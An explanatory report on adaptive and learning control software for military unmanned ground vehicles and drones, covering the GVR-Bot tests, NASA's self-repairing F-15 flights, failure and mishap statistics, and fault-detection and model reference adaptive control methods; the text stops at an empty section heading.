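# Learning control software for military unmanned vehicles and aircraft: reliability, testing and human supervision

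## What learning control software does in an unmanned vehicle

Learning control software steers or stabilises a vehicle using rules that come at least partly from data. Engineers may train it before the vehicle enters service, it may adjust itself while the vehicle moves, or both. Militaries are interested in it mostly as a way to keep damaged vehicles under control. A drone with a jammed control surface, or a ground robot with a slipping track, no longer responds to commands as its designers assumed, and an unmanned vehicle has nobody aboard to feel the difference and correct for it. The US Air Force and NASA began working on the problem in the 1980s with crewed fighters, and later researchers studied it on small robots. In an armed vehicle, this kind of software directly affects only the vehicle's motion, and who or what decides to use the weapon is a separate question.

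### A robot with one weak track

Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC-VFM*, tested such software on the GVR-Bot, a tracked robot weighing about nine kilograms. The US military has bought more than 2,000 of them, according to *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), a call for proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme it opened helped to pay for the test. The researchers had the robot drive figures of eight on an indoor floor, and every few seconds they cut the speed of only the right track by 70%. They made the cut downstream of the controller, which received no signal that anything had changed.

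The robot strayed from its path by a root-mean-square average of 10.2 centimetres with a conventional controller and 7.0 centimetres, or 31% less, with the full adaptive controller. The gain was modest, and the researchers imposed the fault in software on a level floor, but the mechanism is easy to see in this example.

A tracked robot steers by running its two tracks at different speeds. If the software commands one metre per second from both tracks but the right one delivers only 0.3, the robot turns right. To drive straight again, the software has to command a higher speed from the right track, a lower speed from the left, or both. The GVR-Bot's top speed is two metres per second, so a right track that delivers only 30% of the commanded speed reaches at most 0.6 metres per second, and no software can keep the robot straight above that speed. This limit is called control authority, the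 largest force or turning effect that the working actuators (motors, tracks, control surfaces) can still produce.

### Feedback and the control law

Almost all vehicle control uses feedback. A sensor measures what the vehicle is doing, and the software compares the measurement with what the vehicle should be doing and issues an order that reduces the difference, called the error. The robot repeats this cycle 20 times a second. The control law is the rule that turns sensor readings and commands into orders to the motors, tracks or control surfaces. In its simplest form, it multiplies the error by a fixed number, called the gain.

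Any such rule contains an assumption about how strongly the vehicle responds. Lupu and colleagues write the forward speed of a tracked vehicle as

v = u / (1 + κ)

where u is the speed at which the tracks run and κ is the slip. With no slip, the vehicle moves as fast as its tracks. At κ = 1 it moves half as fast, and as κ grows the vehicle comes to a standstill with its tracks still turning. A fixed control law does push back when slip causes an error, but it pushes with a strength that its designers chose for a healthy vehicle on good ground. An adaptive law estimates the response itself. If the sensors show that a command of one produces a speed of a half, the software doubles the command.

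The real controller does this for forward speed and turning together, so the single factor becomes a small table of numbers relating two commands to two motions. The software keeps four correction factors for that table and continuously revises them using two errors, the difference between the desired and measured motion and the difference between the model's predicted motion and the measured motion. Changing the control law in this way while the vehicle is operating is called online adaptation.

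### The four layers of an armed vehicle

Control of an armed unmanned vehicle divides into four layers.

| Layer | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | How hard each motor or control surface works from moment to moment | Speeding up one track to stop a swing |
| Guidance | Which path and speed to follow over the next few seconds | Curving round a wall |
| Mission autonomy | Which route, manoeuvre or task comes next | Turning back to base |
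| Weapon engagement | Whether to fire, when, and at what | Selecting a target and releasing a weapon |

Learning in one layer of a vehicle's software does not mean that the other layers learn. Lupu and colleagues also ran the unarmed GVR-Bot over an obstacle course with a person driving. The robot's built-in controller, at the lowest level, held each track at its commanded speed. It was fixed, and the researchers had no access to it. Their adaptive controller sat just above it, still within the stabilisation layer, and was the only part that adapted online. Above that, a planning program searched through possible short paths and picked one. At the top level, the driver used a joystick to choose where to go.

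A drone could equally have the reverse arrangement, with a trained image classifier that proposes targets and an autopilot whose control law has not changed since manufacture. Saying that a vehicle "uses machine learning" doesn't specify which arrangement it has, and the different arrangements raise very different worries.

Separate layers still exchange information. On the obstacle course, the planner used the adaptive controller's current estimate of how the tracks responded. With the system switched on, the robot took one narrow, winding stretch about 2.5 times more slowly than without it. The researchers attributed this to a software stack that prioritised safety. Adaptation in a lower layer can therefore change how higher layers behave, even if those layers do not learn. On an armed vehicle, it could change how soon the vehicle reaches a firing position or how steadily it points a weapon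 fixed to its hull, but not who or what decides to fire.

### What changes, and when

Under fixed control, engineers write the control law and tune it before delivery. The gains may vary with speed or altitude, but only on a fixed schedule. A frozen controller gets its behaviour from training data but doesn't change in use either, so the two look alike from outside. *The Story of Self-Repairing Flight Control Systems*, a NASA history by Tomayko, describes how engineers at McDonnell Douglas trained a neural network to reproduce the stability properties of an F-15 fighter. The network replaced large look-up tables and shrank the software by a factor of nearly 40. NASA flew a pre-trained network of this kind in 1999, but left the online-learning version out of those flights because it needed more development.

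That later version had two more parts. One program estimated in flight how the aircraft was actually behaving. NASA used a second network to record any difference between these estimates and the pre-trained network's, and to update the aircraft's stability and control figures.

The GVR-Bot's controller combines the two approaches. Lupu and colleagues trained a neural network on 20 minutes of remote-controlled driving to help predict slip from camera images of the ground. They then froze the network, so only the four correction factors that multiply its output kept changing. For the obstacle course, they left the network out and applied the four factors to constant values instead, so the controller could still adapt without a neural network.

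In updates from fleet data, the manufacturer collects recordings from many vehicles, retrains the controller away from the field, tests the result and installs it on every vehicle. Between updates, all the vehicles run the same frozen controller, so testing one copy provides evidence about the others. Online adaptation removes this advantage, because two robots that were identical when they left the depot may have different control laws an hour later if one crossed sand and the other tarmac.

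Learning controllers also differ in how long their changes last. The GVR-Bot's correction factors are reset to a chosen value each time the software starts, and a forgetting term gradually reduces the influence of older data. NASA, by contrast, counted long-term memory among the important features of its online-learning network, which could also grow by adding nodes. Testers of the GVR-Bot have to consider what it might do within one outing, but if a controller has long-term memory, they also have to consider what has happened to that particular vehicle since it was new.

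### What "self-repairing" means

"Self-repairing control" is a term from aviation for a system that detects damage or a fault and compensates with whatever still works. The name is misleading, because the damaged part stays broken until someone on the ground replaces it. NASA's *F-15 Flight Research Facility* gives the example of a damaged aileron, the hinged surface on a wing that rolls an aircraft. The system diagnoses the failure, works out how to reposition the remaining surfaces to make up for it, and shows the pilot the new limits, which might be gentler turns or a narrower range of speeds and altitudes.

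Pilots have always done some of this by hand. Tomayko describes an Israeli F-15 that lost almost its whole right wing in a mid-air collision in 1983 and rolled into a spiralling dive. The pilot regained control with rudder and engine power, lost it again when he slowed down for the approach, regained it, and landed at 250 knots, about twice the normal speed. He didn't know how much of the wing was missing until he stood up in the cockpit afterwards. Engineers at McDonnell Douglas later sawed pieces off a wind-tunnel model and calculated that the damaged aircraft was controllable only within 20 knots either side of a steady flight condition. They were amazed that the pilot had found it. The episode increased interest in software that could find such a condition automatically, and between 1989 and 1990 the Air Force and NASA flew a first system on another F-15.

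Two other technologies have similar names. In the 1960s NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory funded the Self-Testing and Repair computer, a machine for long space missions that would disconnect failed components and switch on spares. More recently, computer scientists have built programs that find faults in source code and write patches for them. An adaptive controller changes only certain numbers in its instructions, such as the GVR-Bot's four factors. The instructions otherwise stay as the engineers wrote them, so adaptation does not remove programming errors.

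### Redundancy, the older answer

Long before self-repairing control, engineers dealt with failure through redundancy, fitting extra sensors, computers or actuators that could do the same job if one failed. Tomayko traces one form of redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed making reliable machines from unreliable parts by duplicating circuits and taking a majority vote among them. IBM used triplicated circuits in the Saturn rocket's computer.

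If each of three channels fails on a given mission with probability p, independently of the others, then a two-out-of-three vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. For a p of one in a hundred, that is about three in ten thousand. But failures are not always independent, because a shell fragment or a collision can disable several channels together. Some parts, such as a fighter's wings, also have no spare.

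Spares also add weight, use power and cost money. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory rejected triplicated circuits for its spacecraft, and Tomayko suggests this may have been because they draw power all the time. A large aircraft can take a bigger engine to carry its spares, but a nine-kilogram robot has little room for them. Buyers who want many cheap vehicles have another reason to avoid spares, because each duplicated part raises the price of a vehicle they half expect to lose. The GVR-Bot has one track on each side, and DARPA's specification lists one inertial sensor unit and one satellite-navigation receiver.

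Software can make up for some of the missing backup hardware. DARPA planned to switch off sensors such as those that measure motor speed, so that competing teams would have to infer the lost readings from other instruments. Failed actuators are harder to compensate for, because the vehicle needs spare control capacity elsewhere. *Flight demonstration of a self repairing flight control system*, a paper on the NASA F-15 tests, says that each of a fighter's control surfaces has force to spare because designers size them for a wide range of speeds and manoeuvres. Tomayko reports that NASA engineers counted nearly 30 surfaces on large transport aircraft that might contribute to control.

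Small vehicles have the most to gain from self-repairing control because they lack redundancy, but they also have little of the surplus capacity that such control draws on. If one of the GVR-Bot's tracks stops dead, the other can do little more than turn the robot in circles. Robert Quaglieri, who led the F-15 project for the Air Force, hoped that self-repairing software would let designers cut the redundancy of future aircraft. They could do so only up to a point, because the software might depend on some of the surplus they removed.

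### Three claims for the software

The main claimed benefit of learning control software is that fewer vehicles will be lost. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* states that the goal of adaptive flight control is better survivability after a failure or damage. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) asks readers to imagine half as many vehicle accidents, but gives no accident count to support that figure. For aircraft, the natural test is the mishap rate, the number of serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. A change in that rate cannot simply be inferred from how much closer a vehicle stays to a painted line on a laboratory floor.

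Advocates also expect learning control software to let vehicles operate for longer without human help. At present, a vehicle that has been damaged, or that soldiers have bolted something onto, may need a skilled technician or a modification that takes months or years to procure. The problem grows as equipment ages. DARPA's *Enabling Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021) cites the Humvee, a military truck with a design life of 15 years, which the armed forces are modernising to serve for more than 37. A controller that relearns how its vehicle behaves could keep it moving until the technician or modification arrives. The benefit can be measured by the time between human interventions and how much the vehicle can still do during that time.

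The last claim is that each vehicle will need less supervision. DARPA observes that recovering a damaged vehicle is now up to its operator. If software did this instead, one person might be able to watch several vehicles. But this goes beyond what the agency set out to build. Its plan also included work on telling the operator, quickly and clearly, what the altered vehicle could still do safely, which gives the operator more to take in. The GVR-Bot on the obstacle course also had a dedicated driver throughout.

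## Working out which failures the software could repair

To judge whether learning control software saves vehicles, a buyer first needs to know how often similar vehicles fail without it. This baseline needs an exact definition of failure, the number of failures, the operating hours over which they happened, and the cause of each one. The causes matter because a controller that compensates perfectly for jammed control surfaces saves no vehicles in a fleet whose losses all come from engine failures and missiles.

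### How ground robots fail

The classic figures on ground robots are about twenty years old. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covers the failures of 13 robots over two years. The robots worked for an average of 8 hours between failures, and their availability, the share of time in which they were fit for use, was below 50%. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) covers 15 robots over three years, and the averages rose to 24 hours and 54%. Because the time between failures tripled with the addition of one year and two robots, a manufacturer who had installed new software in that year could easily have claimed credit for the improvement.

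*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle used by search-and-rescue teams or the military. Eight of the studies were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base, and another covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center. The mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours. Part of that spread comes from differences in what testers count as a failure, as Carlson (2004) points out in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*.

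These averages translate into the chance of finishing a job. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, a robot with a mean time between failures of M hours completes a mission of t hours without one with probability

e^(−t/M)

For a four-hour patrol, that is 51% when M is 6 hours and 82% when M is 20 hours. There is a lot of room for improvement at either end of the range.

How much an adaptive controller could help depends on what causes the failures, and the studies disagree about that. Among the field robots in the 2003 data, the platform caused 42% of failures and the control system 29%. In the 2005 survey, effectors, the parts such as tracks, wheels and arms that a robot uses to act on its surroundings, caused 50% of failures in one study, while the control system caused 54% in another. Carlson and Murphy also list as common causes unstable control systems, platforms designed for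 a narrow range of conditions, short radio range and too little bandwidth for the operator's video.

These percentages don't measure how many failures software could repair. An effector failure might be a track that slips, which the controller can work around, or a track that has come off, which it can't. A control system failure might be a badly tuned control law that makes the robot swing from side to side, which adaptation could help correct, or a dead computer, which can't run the adaptive software at all. Software can't repair any of the radio problems.

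Carlson found that people could repair two-thirds of the failures in two of the data sets by hand in the field. Another data set is more relevant to software repair, because 94% of its failures stopped the robot's task until someone had finished the repair. An adaptive controller could be valuable in those cases even if it prevented no breakdowns, because nobody has to fetch a damaged robot that can still return by itself. All these robots date from the early 2000s or earlier, so the buyer of a current model needs a new count of that model's failures.

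### Accident rates of the large drones

The US Air Force counts aircraft accidents much more strictly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* defines a Class A mishap as one that causes a death or a permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. The cost threshold was $2 million in the late 2010s. The mishap rate includes only Class A mishaps that happen in flight.

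The Air Force has long records for three drones: the MQ-1 Predator; the MQ-9 Reaper, which is larger and carries more weapons; and the RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed high-altitude surveillance aircraft. The published figures cover different combinations of the three. Years here are US fiscal years, which begin in October.

| Year | Aircraft | Class A accidents | Flight hours | Rate per 100,000 hours |
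|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk | 13 | About 342,000 (worked back from the rate) | 3.8 |
| 2016 | All Air Force unmanned aircraft | Not given | Not given | 3.58 |
| 2017 | Reaper | 4 | 292,000 | 1.4 (calculated) |
| 2023 | All Air Force unmanned aircraft | Not given | Not given | 2.91 |

The 2011 figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, and the Reaper's come from Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018). The other two rates come from Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). The 2017 and 2023 figures are the ones first published, and the Air Force later revised both upward. It initially released the 2023 rate without total flight hours, so outsiders couldn't check it.

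The Global Hawk has no separate entry in the table because it had only one Class A accident between 2012 and early 2018, which is too few to give a rate. That is a good record, given that its yearly flight hours almost tripled over the period. By the usual statistics for rare events, one accident is consistent with an expected number anywhere from almost zero to five or six. The Predator has no rate of its own because the 2011 figure combines it with the other two. Its flying hours rose from about 79,000 in 2007 to 239,000 in 2011, so it made up most of the total.

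All three types had high accident rates when they were new. Air Force Times reports that the rates fell sharply as crews gained practice and flew more hours, then levelled off. An engineer at the Air Force Safety Center attributed the fall to redesign of the aircraft. Comparing a young aircraft's accident rates before and after it gets a new controller would therefore be misleading, because the rate would probably have fallen anyway. The fair comparison is with aircraft of the same type flying the same missions in the same years without the software.

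Even in a mature fleet, accident counts are small and vary widely from year to year. The Safety Center logged nine Class A accidents to unmanned aircraft in 2023 and three in 2025 up to 5 August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. It is unclear which drones these totals cover. If a new controller had entered service in 2024, someone would probably have credited it with the drop.

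These rates also aren't directly comparable with the ground-robot figures. Three accidents per 100,000 hours is about one every 33,000 hours, while the robots failed once every 6 to 20 hours. Some of that gap is real, but most of it probably comes from how failures and accidents are defined. A ten-minute stop for a loose cable counts as a robot failure, but the Class A record doesn't include a Reaper that lands safely with a small fault.

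### Losses that never enter the accident rate

Accident rates also leave out most losses to the enemy, and can leave out other losses that happen during combat. In April 2025 an F/A-18 fighter fell off the aircraft carrier *Truman* when the ship manoeuvred during a missile attack. An official told the website Task & Purpose that the Navy did not report this as a safety mishap because it resulted directly from combat (White, *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*).

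The exclusion now matters a great deal for drones. In late May 2026 the Air Force had recorded 11 Class A accidents across all its aircraft in the fiscal year, and its accident rate was the lowest of the decade. Turan's *US military loses roughly 25% of Reaper drone fleet in Iran war* (2026) reports that a general told the Senate that month that the Air Force's Reaper fleet had fallen to about 135, from about 165 before the war. By August the US military had lost at least 45 Reapers in operations against Iran. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) uses the same press count and adds three MQ-1s. A planner could have learned almost nothing from a peacetime accident rate about how many Reapers would be left.

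Iran did not shoot down all 45 Reapers. Business Today's *Pentagon faces $1.3 billion blow*, which summarises a Washington Post report, cites an unnamed official who said that some crashed after their operators lost the communications link. The official did not say how many. An earlier tally in Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* lists 35 lost Reapers: 16 over Iran, 7 that the Houthi movement shot down over Yemen in spring 2025, and 12 in accidents since 2021. Replacing the 16 with the later figure of 45 brings the total to 64. The 12 accidents are then fewer than one in five of the losses, and only some of them involved a fault that a control law could address.

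### Sorting the causes

Whether a control law can compensate for a failure depends on three conditions. The failure must change how the vehicle responds to commands, because if the vehicle responds normally but is on the wrong course, the controller has no error to correct. The remaining actuators must have enough control authority. The software must also act while the vehicle is in its recoverable set, the states from which it can return to safe motion.

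Control authority is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a drone rolls using two equal control surfaces and one of them jams. If it jams halfway over, the software can use half of the other surface's travel to cancel the unwanted roll and the other half to steer. If it jams fully over, cancelling the roll takes all of the other surface's travel and leaves none for steering. The drone can then fly straight in still air, but the first gust that pushes it in the direction of the unwanted roll will roll it over.

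| Cause | What the controller has to work with | Can the control law compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed or missing control surface | The other surfaces | Often, with gentler turns |
| Weak or slipping track | The other track, and a lower speed | Often, unless the track stops |
| New load or shifted weight | Every actuator, on a vehicle that responds differently | Usually, if the vehicle can still balance |
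| Damaged wing or hull | Healthy actuators on a changed vehicle | Sometimes |
| Lost engine or electrical power | Steering at most, for as long as the vehicle keeps moving | No, though it may soften the landing |
| Lost radio link | A healthy vehicle without orders | No |
| Shoot-down | Usually very little | Rarely |
| Wrong orders | A healthy vehicle that obeys them | No |

The loss of a Reaper over the Mediterranean in December 2024 belongs in the lost-power category. The coupling between the engine and the propeller failed, and the propeller came off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the crew spent the next 16 minutes working through checklists as the aircraft descended, then shut down the engine and made a forced landing on the water. They still had enough control to attempt that landing, but no adjustment of the control surfaces could replace the lost thrust. The Air Force never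 recovered the wreckage, so investigators couldn't determine why the coupling broke. That hardly affects the classification, because the engine data showed what the failure did to the aircraft.

A lost link is harder to classify. The fault is in the radio, and the control law can keep the aircraft level without it. But nobody can choose where the aircraft goes, so it needs mission autonomy that can fly it home and land it. Such software might well have saved some of the Reapers that crashed this way, but it is a different layer from the control law, so a maker of adaptive controllers shouldn't count those crashes among the ones its product could prevent.

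Investigators attributed some of the 12 accidental Reaper losses to pilots' mistakes, whether from workload or other causes. An adaptive control law carries out a mistaken command just as it does a correct one, and may do so more accurately than the old control law did.

Enemy fire damages aircraft to varying degrees. The Congressional Research Service lists an F-35A fighter that Iranian ground fire damaged and an A-10 attack aircraft that crashed after enemy fire struck it. Self-repairing control might keep an aircraft flying after moderate damage, such as a lost wingtip or a severed control cable, but a count of Reapers lost to enemy fire doesn't show how many had damage of that kind. A damaged Reaper that stayed in the air might also have been hit by a second missile, since the Reaper is slow and often flies low.

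### A worked example

With the causes sorted, the possible benefit is a short calculation. Every number in this example is invented. A fleet loses L = 5 vehicles per 100,000 hours. A share r = 30% of those losses comes from faults that the software could repair, and in a share s = 70% of those cases it succeeds. It therefore prevents

L × r × s = 5 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 1.05

losses per 100,000 hours, and the loss rate falls from 5 to 3.95. That is a reduction of 21%, from a controller that succeeds 70% of the time.

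The software can also cause losses of its own, by adapting when nothing is wrong or by adapting in the wrong direction. If it causes c of them per 100,000 hours, the new loss rate is

L × (1 − r × s) + c

With c = 0.3 the rate is 4.25, and the reduction shrinks to 15%. At c = 1.05 the rate is back at 5, so the software has no benefit, and at higher values of c the fleet would be better off without it.

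The software can help only when a repairable fault would otherwise end in a loss, which happens 1.5 times per 100,000 hours, or about once in 67,000 hours. Because it can do harm in every hour it runs, it breaks even only if it causes no more than one loss in about 95,000 hours of running, nearly all of them on healthy vehicles. This is an argument for keeping adaptation switched off until something has clearly gone wrong, although the switch itself could also fail.

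The same invented shares give very different results on other baselines. If a ground robot that fails every 8 hours had 21% fewer failures, it would fail every 10 hours. The crew would welcome that, and testers could confirm it within months. Of the 64 Reapers lost, 12 were lost in accidents, and the software could have saved 21% of those, which is two or three aircraft, or 4% of all the losses.

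Even a real 21% reduction would be hard to see in an aircraft fleet's record. At the Reaper's 292,000 hours a year, the invented fleet would expect about 15 losses a year without the software and between 11 and 12 with it. Chance alone makes a yearly count of 15 vary by about four in either direction. Two such fleets, one with the software and one without, would have to fly for about 11 years before the difference in their total losses was twice its typical chance variation. If the software also caused 0.3 losses per 100,000 hours, this would take more than 22 years. That is too long to wait, so any decision to adopt the software has to rest mostly on separate estimates of r, s and c.

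### Which numbers are missing

The present loss rate, L, is the best known of the four inputs, at least for the Air Force's large drones in peacetime. But L will rise if designers remove spare actuators because they trust the software, and the calculation must then be redone with the higher figure.

The accident totals above are not enough to estimate r. An analyst would have to read the investigation reports and decide, for each accident, whether the vehicle still had enough control authority and time to recover. Even then, the sample would be small. If 4 of the 12 accidental Reaper losses were repairable, r would be 33%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 65%. In the invented fleet, that uncertainty alone would put losses prevented anywhere from 0.35 to 2.3 per 100,000 hours. At the low end, a controller that caused 0.3 losses per 100,000 hours would be barely worth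 having.

The success rate, s, is easy to overestimate. Pilots and existing autopilots already save some damaged aircraft, and L does not include these. The remaining losses probably involve many of the harder faults, because the crew could not recover from them. A controller that handles 70% of the faults engineers choose for a demonstration may handle a much smaller share of the faults that caused these losses.

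Old accident records can't be used to estimate c, because the vehicles in them didn't carry the software. To show with 95% confidence that c is below the break-even value of 1.05, the invented fleet would have to fly about 285,000 hours without a loss caused by the software, which is close to what the whole Reaper fleet flew in 2017. Showing that c is below 0.3 would take about a million hours without such a loss.

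## Choosing how the controller detects damage and adapts

How often a controller saves a damaged vehicle depends a good deal on how it detects that the vehicle has changed. Of the five main methods, some diagnose a specific fault before responding, some correct continuously without identifying a fault, and the newest are trained on simulated faults. A small example that can be worked by hand shows what each method must achieve and the limits they all share.

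### Losing half of the control

Suppose a vehicle tends to drift away from steady motion, as a drone with an unstable airframe does. Let x be the deviation, x′ the rate at which it changes, and u the order to the actuator, which can't exceed 1 in either direction:

x′ = x + bu

The number b is the actuator's effectiveness, or how strongly one unit of command changes the vehicle's motion. Control engineers call the vehicle, excluding its controller, the plant. Without control, any deviation of this plant grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second.

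The designers want x to follow a command r, and they want errors to die away at a rate of 2, so that 86% of an error is gone after one second. In textbook terms, they want a closed-loop pole at −2. On the healthy vehicle b is 1, and the control law

u = −3x + 2r

does the job. Substituting it into the plant gives x′ = −2x + 2r, which settles where x equals r. The gains are −3 on the state and 2 on the command.

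Now suppose damage halves b. With the old gains, x′ = −0.5x + r, so the vehicle corrects errors four times more slowly. It also settles at 2r, so it responds twice as strongly to every command as the operator or the guidance software expects. To restore the designed behaviour, the controller must change its gains to −6 and 4.

Those gains don't restore the full range of deviations the vehicle can recover from. A deviation of size x pushes the vehicle outward with strength x, and the actuator can push back with strength b at most. Once x exceeds b, the vehicle moves further away even with the actuator at its limit. A fall in b from 1 to 0.5 therefore shrinks the recoverable range from deviations below 1 to those below 0.5. Learning can't restore the lost half, because the limit comes from the hardware.

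The right gains still matter a great deal within the smaller set. With the old gains, a command of 0.3 drives x towards 0.6, and the vehicle is lost when x passes 0.5. The new gains make x settle at 0.3 instead. Adaptation raises the largest safe command for the damaged vehicle from 0.25 to 0.5.

The controller may also have limited time to adapt. If damage cut b to a quarter of its original value, the old gains would no longer stabilise the vehicle. With a command of zero, a deviation of 0.1 would grow to 0.25, the new edge of the recoverable set, in 3.7 seconds. A deviation of 0.2 would reach 0.25 in 0.9 seconds. A method that needs two seconds to find new gains would therefore save the vehicle only in the first case.

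Designers may prefer not to restore the original response in full. Gains of −6 and 4 require twice the actuator movement, so the actuator reaches its limit at half the deviation. This does little harm in the one-dimensional example, because an actuator at its limit still pushes in the right direction. But an aircraft has to control pitch, roll and yaw together, and a surface that reaches its limit controlling one of them can't move further to control the others. *Innovative Gain Reconfiguration for Active Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (2024) describes the set of accelerations that an aircraft's actuators can produce, and shows that this set shrinks when a surface locks in place. In the paper's simulation, a controller with fixed gains commanded accelerations outside the smaller set, and the aircraft tended towards loss of control. The solution was to choose gains that command smaller accelerations,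 which makes the aircraft less agile. The equivalent in the one-dimensional example is to use gains of −4 and 2, with which the system still settles at the right value but corrects errors more slowly, at a rate of 1.

### Detecting the fault and redistributing the work

The most direct method is to diagnose the damage. *On the Selection of Calculable Residual Generators for UAV Fault Diagnosis* (2017) defines a fault as a deviation of a system's parameters or structure from their nominal condition. To find a fault, the software runs a model of the healthy vehicle alongside the real one and subtracts the predicted motion from the measured motion. The difference, called the residual, should be zero when nothing is wrong.

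In the example, the healthy model predicts a rate of change of x + u, while the sensors measure x + 0.5u. The residual is −0.5u, so it is proportional to the command u. When the command is zero, the residual is also zero, however bad the damage. A rudder that jams in its central position on a straight leg may therefore go undetected until the first turn.

Sensor noise and modelling errors keep residuals away from zero, so the software needs an alarm threshold. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) describes a scheme for an aircraft with three sensors each for airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. For every sensor, the software predicts the next reading, subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, and takes the root mean square of these differences over a sliding window. If the result exceeds the threshold,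 the software marks the sensor as faulty and stops using it. Designers set the threshold from the residuals of fault-free systems to avoid false alarms.

Avoiding false alarms delays detection. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and the software checks 20 independent readings a second. A threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 18 seconds. Reducing that to one every 100 hours requires a threshold of about 5.3 standard deviations. If the fault shifts the residual by only one standard deviation, the software must then average about 28 readings, or 1.4 seconds of data, to have a 50% chance of detecting the fault.

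*Active Fault Tolerant Flight Control System Design* (2016) simulated a drone losing 50% or 70% of its engine power, and the fault alarm went off within seconds. That is probably soon enough for an aircraft that can glide, but it would be too late for the vehicle described above, which had 0.9 seconds to spare.

To identify the broken part after an alarm, the software can run several observers, programs that use the control commands and sensor readings to estimate quantities that aren't measured directly. Engineers design each observer to be insensitive to a different group of actuators, so the pattern of residuals across all of them identifies the faulty one. *Fault-Tolerant Control Allocation* (2013) shows that if each residual has at most k independent components, its observers can isolate up to k − 1 actuator faults at once. A shell fragment that damages several control surfaces could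 cause more faults than this, even if the software could diagnose each kind of damage on its own.

Once the software knows which actuator is weak and by how much, it redistributes the work among the actuators, a step called control allocation. Suppose two surfaces together must produce one unit of roll. When both are healthy, each supplies half. If the first loses half its effectiveness, the software can choose the two commands that still produce one unit of roll and have the smallest sum of squares. These are 0.4 for the damaged surface and 0.8 for the healthy one, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.

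*An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) applies reallocation to a simulated drone switching to fixed-wing flight. One fault halved the effectiveness of the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, which had no backup in that mode. Reallocation kept the pitch angle close to that of the healthy aircraft, whereas without it the error reached 15 degrees. The method could not have compensated for a complete elevator failure, because it relied on the elevator's remaining effectiveness.

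Reallocation depends on an accurate estimate of the fault, and faults can change after they appear. In *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026), an observer tracks the changing size of actuator and sensor faults, and the controller uses these estimates to correct its commands and sensor readings. A learned controller assists a conventional one. It was trained only on yaw, the left and right swing of the nose, but the same learned rule is also used for pitch and roll. The paper tests the full system in simulation.

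The main advantage of detecting damage before adapting is that a healthy vehicle keeps its original control law unless there is a false alarm. However, designers have to foresee the fault, or at least its type. Damage that matches none of the observers may trigger the alarm without providing the controller with a useful response.

### Model reference adaptive control

Model reference adaptive control skips the diagnosis. The software calculates how the vehicle ought to respond to each command, and keeps adjusting the gains until the real vehicle responds that way. The desired response is the reference model, which in the example is

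xₘ′ = −2xₘ + 2r

The control law has two adjustable gains, u = kₓx + kᵣr, and the error is e = x − xₘ. The update law changes the gains continuously:

kₓ′ = −γxe

kᵣ′ = −γre

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If x and r are positive and the vehicle has gone further than the model, its orders are too positive, and the update law lowers both gains.

To prove that this works, engineers use an argument named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The idea is to find a single quantity that measures everything still wrong with the system, and then to show that it never rises. Write gₓ and gᵣ for the gaps between the current gains and the ideal ones. Some algebra gives

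e′ = −2e + b(gₓx + gᵣr)

The quantity to watch combines the tracking error with the errors in the gains:

V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)(gₓ² + gᵣ²)

As time passes, the first part of V changes at the rate −2e² + be(gₓx + gᵣr). The second part changes at the rate −be(gₓx + gᵣr), because the update law has exactly the form needed to cancel the unknown terms. What is left is

V′ = −2e²

V can't go below zero and never rises, so the error and the gains stay within bounds. The error must also shrink to zero, because if it kept returning to some fixed size, V would eventually become negative.

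The proof never uses the value of b, which is why the method suits damage that nobody has measured. It does depend on several assumptions:

- Some fixed pair of gains would give exactly the desired response.
- The sign of b is known, so a positive order still pushes in the positive direction.
- After the damage, b stays constant while the gains adapt.
- The sensors measure x accurately and without delay.
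- The actuator never reaches its limit.
- Nothing else affects the motion, such as gusts or a flexing wing.

A military vehicle will violate some of these, and the controller can then become unstable.

Even if every assumption holds, the gains may never reach −6 and 4. Suppose the vehicle is holding a steady command of 0.2 when b halves. The deviation rises above 0.2, and the update law lowers both gains. kₓ should fall, but kᵣ, which starts at 2, should rise to 4. Solving the equations shows that the gains settle at about −3.6 and 1.6, whatever the speed of adaptation. With those values the vehicle holds 0.2 exactly, so the error is zero and adaptation stops. But the vehicle then starts to correct for the next gust at a rate of 0.8 instead of the 2 the designers wanted.

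With a constant command, many pairs of gains give the same steady result, so the software can't use the data to distinguish between them. The software needs commands that vary enough to separate the effects of the two gains, a condition called persistent excitation. A zero tracking error on a long straight leg is therefore poor evidence that the controller has learned how the damaged vehicle behaves.

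### L1 adaptive control

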